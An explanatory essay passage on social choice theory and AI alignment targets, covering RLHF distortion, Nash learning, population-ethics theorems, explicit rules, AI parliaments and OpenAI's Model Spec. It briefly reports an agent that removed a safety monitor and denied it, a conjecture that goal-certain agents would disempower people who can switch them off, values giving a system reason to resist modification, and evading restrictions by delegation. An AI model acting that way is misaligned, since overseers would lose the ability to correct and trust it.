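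Arrow's conditions also leave out much of what a developer can use. A language model only has to produce good responses, not a ranking. It can choose among them at random or give different ones to different users. People's noisy choices also reveal something about how strongly they feel, since they make fewer mistakes when the difference matters more to them. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how well a model can serve a population.

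### How much welfare RLHF can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study that question using distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could achieve to the average utility that training achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user prefers y to z with probability σ(β × (u(y) − u(z))). With β = 5, users choose the option with higher utility 99% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

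Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from response S and nothing from any other, while 80% get nothing from S and 0.1 from each of the others. S has an average utility of 0.2, two and a half times the others' 0.08. But with β = 5, every response, including S, wins almost exactly half its comparisons, so the data give no reason to pick S. In general, for large β, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2.

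A second comparison from each user would help. If a user's errors are independent, S would win both of that user's comparisons about 31% of the time, while any other response would win both 25% of the time when compared with two of its equals. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people the population contains.

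If the model may change as much as necessary, RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². It can be far worse when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, and β = 10 gives a concrete case:

- Nearly all users get 1 from c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b. One user in 5,000 gets 1 from b and nothing from the others.
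- For every comparison of a with b, annotators make 25,000 of a with c and 25,000 of b with c.
- Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because of its few enthusiasts, so b gets a higher reward than a.
- The original model gives a and b half the time each and almost never gives c. Training can't make c common without changing the model too much, so it makes b common instead.

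The model's average utility is then about 0.0002, which is 1/500 of the 0.1 it would have achieved by always giving *a*.

This case depends on annotators spending nearly all their time on a response that the model almost never gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, shows that such a mismatch causes the exponential loss. When annotators compare responses sampled from the original model, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards has distortion that grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

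That seems fair as a judgment on averages, and it suggests an easy precaution: collecting comparisons of the model's own outputs. The guarantee is still modest, since with β = 10 even the best method can fall short by a factor of five. A method can also achieve a high average while serving a minority badly.

### "Mission Impossible"

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that no single model can be morally aligned with everyone. It counts a model as universally aligned if every action the model might take is acceptable to every group. It assumes that each group has consistent standards, that some groups disagree about some action, and that the model has to give a substantive answer.

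The conclusion doesn't follow from those assumptions. Suppose one group accepts both a frank answer and a tactful one, and another accepts only the tactful one. The groups disagree about frankness, but a model that is always tactful satisfies both. The argument must also assume a situation in which no available action is acceptable to everyone. Such situations surely exist, but once we assume one, the impossibility follows immediately, without any social choice theory.

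The paper also argues that combining preferences can produce a model that fails every group. If each of N groups has a different favourite action, which it scores 1, and gives the other groups' favourites a low score, ε, then a model that chooses each favourite equally often gets an average score of ε + (1 − ε)/N from each group. If ε is 0.2 and every group requires an average of at least 0.5, three groups are enough for the model to fail them all, because each gives it about 0.47.

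This is a drawback of compromise by lottery, but the model doesn't have to give each group's favourite an equal chance. Habib and colleagues derive the equal lottery from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about voters who gain by lying and doesn't imply that the lottery should be equal. Always choosing one group's favourite would satisfy that group but would be hard to justify to the other two.

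### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model without rewards. Two versions of the model answer the same prompt, and each learns to give responses that people will prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, at which people would prefer no rival's responses more than half the time. For a fixed list of responses, an old voting rule called maximal lotteries selects the same equilibrium.

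With A, B and C, the equilibrium is always to answer A, since A beats both rivals. When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a lottery over the options. In the councillors' cycle, with margins of five, three and one votes, the park has a probability of 5/9, the clinic 3/9 and the school 1/9, whereas Split Cycle chose the clinic. Any single project ties with this lottery on average.

Under the assumptions of Gölz and colleagues, Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user, even if the model has to stay close to its original behaviour. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the results, though adding near-copies can. Liu and colleagues add that Nash learning gives varied responses exactly when no response beats all the others, and present this as a way to preserve minority preferences. But in the example with A, B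 and C, Nash learning would always give A to the 40% who rank it last, whereas RLHF would give them their favourite.

### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Developers can train a separate reward model for each group of annotators, or a single model that takes account of who is asking. But people belong to many groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can divide a population into up to 1,023 combinations, with little data about each.

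Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that keeps a separate lottery for each group and gives each user a mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. They prove that, given enough data, it matches the best possible distortion bound for every group at once. They tested it on simulated comparisons, one per person, based on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served of six groups, the policy's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which learns a single policy for the whole population. Nash learning did worse on this measure than choosing a coffee at random, which scored 1.12. They chose the groups partly after looking at a sample of the data, so the exact figures may not carry over to other groupings.

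Personalized answers can't resolve disagreements about decisions that affect everyone, such as who gets a donated kidney. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a single shared policy and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome. This lets them summarize all of a system's decisions in one list of numbers, its impact, and calculate each person's welfare as a weighted sum of those numbers. Finding the policy with the highest total welfare becomes a linear optimization problem, to which a planner can add limits on how much anyone may lose.

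Suppose a system decides which of two patients gets a kidney. Half of its decisions are between a younger and an older patient, and half are between a patient who has waited longer and one who has waited less. Ann gains 4 when the younger patient is chosen over the older one, and Ben loses 2. Both gain 1 when the patient who has waited longer is chosen. Always favouring youth and long waits gives the highest combined gain. Compared with tossing a coin, it leaves Ann better off by an average of 1.25 per decision and Ben worse off by 0.25. If nobody may do worse than under the coin toss, the policy with the highest combined gain still always favours long waits but chooses the younger patient only 75% of the time. Ann's average gain falls to 0.75, and Ben breaks even.

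Wojtowicz and colleagues apply such rules to real preferences about kidneys, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. They also show that a single model can reproduce the average effect of a random dictatorship. Comparisons of responses don't measure different people's utilities on a common scale, so a planner who wants to protect Ben must first decide how his loss of 2 compares with Ann's gain of 4.

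## Which findings bear on the choice of an alignment target

An AI system's alignment target is what its developers decide it should aim for. Training a model on people's comparisons is one way to set that target. Developers could instead give the system a utility function to maximize, a list of rules, or the job of following its users' instructions. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) notes that the right target may depend on what the system can do. An assistant that can affect only its owner might reasonably serve the owner's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future shouldn't depend on one person's whims. The theorems and paradoxes matter more for some targets than for others.

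### A three-part test

A finding bears on a target if all three of these conditions hold:

- Reliance: the target relies on the assumptions that clash.
- Reach: a capable system pursuing the target would meet cases in which they clash.
- No cheap escape: any change that removes the clash costs something people care about.

For example, a navigation program that minimizes travel time has a utility function, so it relies on a complete and transitive ranking. But it never compares populations of different sizes, so Arrhenius's theorems don't bear on it. Reach is often the hardest condition to judge, because it depends on what a system will be able to affect. A program that draws up hospital rotas doesn't affect how many people are born, but one that plans a country's health spending does.

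### A single utility function

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the system chooses the option with the highest expected number. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order has no cycles, so the resulting ranking is complete and transitive. A utility function that covers populations of different sizes must therefore violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions.

Suppose a system plans a country's health spending for the next 50 years. One plan leads to a population of 50 million people at welfare 80, and another leads to 90 million at 50. The total view favours the larger population, by 4.5 billion to 4 billion. The average view favours the smaller one, and so does a critical-level view with its level at 20, by 3 billion to 2.7 billion. The views disagree even though these numbers are ordinary, so the system's choice depends on which formula its designers picked.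 They could tell it to ignore anyone whose existence depends on its decisions, but if a plan led to the births of thousands of children with a painful disease, the system would then give their suffering no weight.

Eckersley concludes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have utility functions. He argues that learning the function from human choices doesn't help, because the learned function still ranks everything and the people who train it have the same conflicting intuitions as everyone else.

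Mixing several theories into one formula doesn't help either. Suppose the designers add total welfare to eight billion times average welfare, so that the two parts have equal weight in a world of eight billion people. Eight billion people at welfare 50 then have a value of 800 billion, while eight trillion people at welfare 1 have a value of just over 8 trillion, nearly all of it from the total. Eckersley warns that a technology that allows a much larger population can make the average irrelevant and so bring back the Repugnant Conclusion.

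The designers could also accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which to accept. This is the weakest part of his case. The signatories of the 2021 statement on the Repugnant Conclusion agreed that a ranking can be adequate even if it implies that conclusion. Also, a function for one country's health budget only has to work for populations that the budget could produce. His argument is stronger for a system with no such limits on what it can affect.

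Fanaticism also counts against a utility function with no upper limit. People who compare a handful of health programmes rarely encounter a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives. A system that can generate millions of projects will find many such chances, and the one with the most exaggerated estimate is likely to rank first. The health planner can easily avoid this by leaving everything beyond the country's borders and the next 50 years out of its utility function. An open-ended agent would need a limit on the value of the whole universe, and its choices might then depend on how many people live in other galaxies.

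Other findings have little bearing on utility functions. The paradoxes of deontic logic are about duties, which a utility function doesn't contain. Eckersley sets aside Arrow's theorem because its restrictions may not apply to AI systems, although somebody must then measure different people's welfare on one scale. The difficulty of computing the best plan matters less than it seems, because the health planner can settle for a good plan and check it against the results.

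### Explicit rules

A rule such as "never give out a patient's records" is about the system's own actions. Following it doesn't require ranking populations or combining votes, and a program can quickly check a plan against it. The check is no longer quick if a rule also requires the system to prevent harm, as Asimov's first law does, because the system then has to compare its plan with every alternative.

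Chisholm's paradox matters only if a program derives its duties in standard deontic logic. A clinic might tell its chatbot never to send records to the wrong person, and to inform the patient if it does. Developers can avoid the paradox by encoding these instructions in a logic that ranks possible worlds from better to worse, or by letting a language model read them in English.

Conflicts between rules are harder to avoid. Suppose the chatbot must also warn anyone it knows to be in danger. One patient's records reveal that he is poisoning his brother, and the chatbot can't warn the brother without disclosing what they contain. If both rules are absolute, whatever it does is forbidden. The clinic could rank the rules in advance, but the right order may vary, since a warning matters more than privacy when the danger is poison but less when it is a cold.

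Absolute rules also need a way to handle small probabilities. A company might forbid its model ever to help anyone build a biological weapon. Almost any answer about biology has some tiny chance of helping, so the model must either refuse nearly all biology questions or ignore chances below a threshold. If the threshold is one in a billion per answer, and the model gives a billion answers a day that fall just below it, the company should expect about one answer a day to help a weapon-maker. The company could instead cap the total risk across all answers, but deciding which answers to allow would then mean weighing usefulness against risk, which the absolute rule was meant to avoid.

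The problem of how to describe an action affects written rules as well as Kant's test. A model forbidden to delete a file could ask another program to delete it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's description of how its models should behave now prohibits them from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. That closes one loophole, but a capable system may find others that nobody has thought of.

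### Pooled preferences

Alignment research relies heavily on people's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. All 94 came from a search for work citing four influential publications, most of which are about training with human feedback, so preferences were likely to dominate.

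Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that developers can't avoid settling moral questions by pooling preferences. Somebody still has to decide whose preferences count, how to record and weigh them, and which rule combines them.

One example is a platform deciding whether to censor "Napalm Girl", a famous wartime photograph of a naked child. Censoring it respects norms about protecting children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available, but raises concerns about the child's dignity. If the platform counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If any consideration against an option can veto it, both options are forbidden.

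Asking users doesn't remove such choices. Suppose 600 users want to leave the photograph up and 400 want to censor it. Majority rule would leave it up, but a rule that lets a large minority block upsetting images would censor it. The majority might also change if the platform asked only parents.

A technical-looking condition can contain a moral view, as Baum and Slavkovik argue and their own definition illustrates. One of their minimal requirements for combining moral values is that adding a positive value must always raise the result. If the values are people's welfare, this rules out average utilitarianism, because adding a person whose welfare is positive but below average lowers the average.

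Baum and Slavkovik don't reject pooling, but they want developers to state its assumptions openly and be ready to revise them. They also think some decisions should stay with individuals. If someone wants their phone to block nude images, other people's preferences shouldn't override that. Sen's paradox therefore bears on pooled targets that cover people's private lives. Leaving private settings out of the pool easily avoids the paradox for a phone, but not for a doorbell camera that also films the neighbours.

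Arrow's theorem matters less, because developers can give up independence of irrelevant alternatives and still have a usable rule. RLHF gives it up, for example. Without that condition, adding near-copies of an answer can change which answer wins.

The population theorems are relevant even to a poll of living people, because polling only the living is already a choice about whose interests count. Eckersley worries that pooling existing people's preferences could lead to a "dictatorship of the present". If today's adults voted on the two health plans, the 40 million extra people in the larger population would count only as much as the voters cared about them. Fanaticism is less of a threat here if each person has one vote or rates outcomes on a limited scale, because nobody can then outweigh everyone else by claiming that an outcome is worth 10¹⁶ lives.

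### An incomplete or uncertain ranking

Eckersley proposes that high-stakes systems should be explicitly uncertain about which outcomes are better. A system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign probabilities to different rankings, and consult people when it can't decide. He proves that an impossibility theorem based on a cycle implies a minimum amount of uncertainty for such a system.

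The mere addition paradox is a cycle of three comparisons. Its premises are that A (ten excellent lives) is better than B (twenty fairly good lives), that B is better than A+ (ten excellent lives and ten less good ones), and that A+ is at least as good as A. Suppose a system accepts the first two premises and leaves only A+ and A unranked. Transitivity makes A better than A+, so the pair is ranked after all. The same problem arises if only one of the other pairs is left unranked. The system therefore has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open, for example by ranking B above A+ and leaving A unranked against both. The proof works for cycles of any length.

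The version with probabilities assumes that some complete ranking is correct, but the system doesn't know which. Every complete ranking of the three populations breaks at least one premise, so the probabilities that the premises are false must add up to at least 1. At least one premise must therefore have a probability of 1/3 or more of being false. A system can reach this minimum by giving each of these rankings a probability of 1/3:

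| Ranking, best first | Premise that it breaks |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, A+ | A+ is at least as good as A |
| B, A+, A | A is better than B |
| A+, A, B | B is better than A+ |

For a cycle of n comparisons, the minimum is 1/n, which is very small when the cycle is long. The devil's 50,000 trades and the judgement that the first ticket is better than the last form a cycle of 50,001 comparisons, so a system could be 99.998% sure of each one without contradicting itself.

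A system that leaves some pairs of populations unranked still doesn't fully satisfy Arrhenius's conditions. Eckersley's theorem implies that it must fail to meet them on at least two comparisons, whereas a complete ranking may need to violate them on only one. The incomplete system's advantage is that it never ranks those pairs in the wrong order.

A more practical problem, which Eckersley calls the largest difficulty, is that the system still has to decide what to do. He suggests it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equally good or, if it is very capable, do research to break the tie. He admits none of these is ideal. If the health planner can't rank its two plans and does nothing, last year's budget stays in force, and that budget also affects how many people are born. If it asks a minister, she may have the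 same conflicting intuitions.

Probabilities give more guidance but can lead the system in a circle. The three rankings in the table give each premise a probability of 2/3. A system that always switches to the option that is probably better would go from A+ to B, then to A, then back to A+. This cycle has the same structure as the councillors' voting cycle, with rankings in place of councillors.

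Eckersley suggests that a system choose the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. If A, A+ and B are all available, each has a 1/3 chance of being best, so the system asks. But if it is offered them two at a time, one option in each pair has a 2/3 chance of being better. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the system would cycle through the three options without asking for supervision, unless it kept a record of its earlier choices.

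Eckersley also hopes that uncertainty will make powerful systems less dangerous. He conjectures that nearly all powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will try to disempower others, but that agents with uncertain goals won't unless the others probably threaten a wide range of goals. He proves neither claim, and the exception is large because people who can switch a system off threaten almost any goal it might have.

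### A parliament of AI systems

Dale and Saad propose another way to make a system cautious. They worry that evolutionary debunking arguments, which claim that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, might convince a capable AI to abandon the values it had learned. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which acts only when its members largely agree. An argument that misleads one member may not mislead the others, and if disagreement keeps the parliament from acting, people can usually correct that later.

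As a toy example, Dale and Saad imagine a parliament of three copies of the language model GPT-4, playing a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers show them fabricated evidence that our belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to moral truth. The members then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the victim is hypothetical. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no.

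This protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each wrongly votes yes 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three do so once in a million votes. But copies of one model may all be misled by the same argument, so all three could wrongly vote yes close to 1% of the time. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' architecture and training data as well as their prompts. They also warn that letting members debate could encourage groupthink and collusion.

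Eckersley argues that a parliament of moral theories doesn't escape the impossibility theorems, but he means a parliament that produces a complete ranking. Dale and Saad's parliament can decline to act, so it can leave options unranked. It may still cycle among options if it requires too little agreement. Suppose its members are evenly divided among the three rankings in the table. Two-thirds of them support each switch in the cycle, so the parliament would cycle under majority voting. Requiring more than two-thirds support prevents cycles of three options, but preventing cycles of 100 options requires more than 99%. Consensus prevents cycles of every length but gives each member a veto.

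Dale and Saad accept that their approach is much less appealing where waiting is dangerous, as in combat or highway driving. If a car's parliament is split between braking, swerving left and swerving right, the car hits the obstacle.

### Following instructions within limits

OpenAI's alignment target is its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Model Spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

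Mowshowitz observes that these values frequently conflict. The Spec handles conflicting instructions through a chain of command in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Users can explicitly override some of the Spec's principles, and context alone can override its weaker guidelines.

This ranking of instructions by source is a simple way to avoid many conflicts between rules, but it doesn't settle those between instructions from the same person. A user might tell an agent to finish a report by noon and to check every figure, when there is time for only one. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec tells the model to consider both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, and to ask when it needs clarification.

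OpenAI also rejects maximization as a goal for its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It explains that if models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. A model that follows this policy doesn't need to rank populations, so Arrhenius's theorems have little bearing on it.

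However, a user can bring the problems back. If a foundation tells an agent to maximize the expected number of lives saved, the agent might choose research with a one-in-a-million chance of success over clinics that would certainly save a thousand people. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec tells the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences, but not to treat that prediction as the user's decision. The agent should therefore point out that the research will almost certainly save nobody, and let the foundation's director decide. Consulting the director is easy for one large grant, but not for an agent that makes thousands of small grants a day.

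The Spec relies on fixed limits when the stakes are extreme. Mowshowitz reports that its red lines are unchanged and that models must support correction and shutdown. As with other absolute rules, someone has to decide how much risk of crossing a red line is acceptable. Under the Spec, models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that calculated expected harm might discount that harm by 99% if it were 99% sure it was being tested.

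Baum and Slavkovik's question of who makes the moral choices also applies to these limits. In an earlier edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as a goal, alongside preventing serious harm to users and others.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Impossibility theorems need exactly stated conditions, so they are less relevant to a target that describes good character. The findings about learning virtues from examples matter more, because this kind of target depends on the model generalizing as its developers intend.

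### Are the paradoxes too remote to matter?

A sceptic could reply that a chatbot that helps with spreadsheets will never have to choose between ten billion excellent lives and a trillion poor ones. Present failures come from training that doesn't produce the behaviour developers asked for. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced tests to measure how well the models follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the update, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. No principles clashed, since oversight required the agent to leave the monitor alone and honesty required it to admit what it had done.

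The sceptic is right about that failure, and right that most present systems never encounter the cases in the population theorems. Eckersley grants that the stakes are lower today but argues that bureaucracies and their decision tools already face the same tensions. A series of small decisions can violate a principle that nobody would knowingly violate in a single decision, and staff may not question a tool's recommendations. A program that divides a hospital's budget between fertility treatment and cancer care affects how many people will exist, even though it is far from superintelligent.

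Training failures and conflicts between axioms also overlap. A model trained to follow its RLHF rewards more closely would more reliably reproduce the flaws of the underlying voting rule, such as its sensitivity to near-copies of an option.

The sceptic's argument also supports some targets more than others. If a system follows instructions or asks when it is unsure, and people can still correct it, people can postpone deciding how to rank populations until a decision depends on it. A utility function that covers populations contains an answer from the start, and changing that answer later may be difficult because, as Dale and Saad point out, many values give a system reason to prevent anyone from modifying them.
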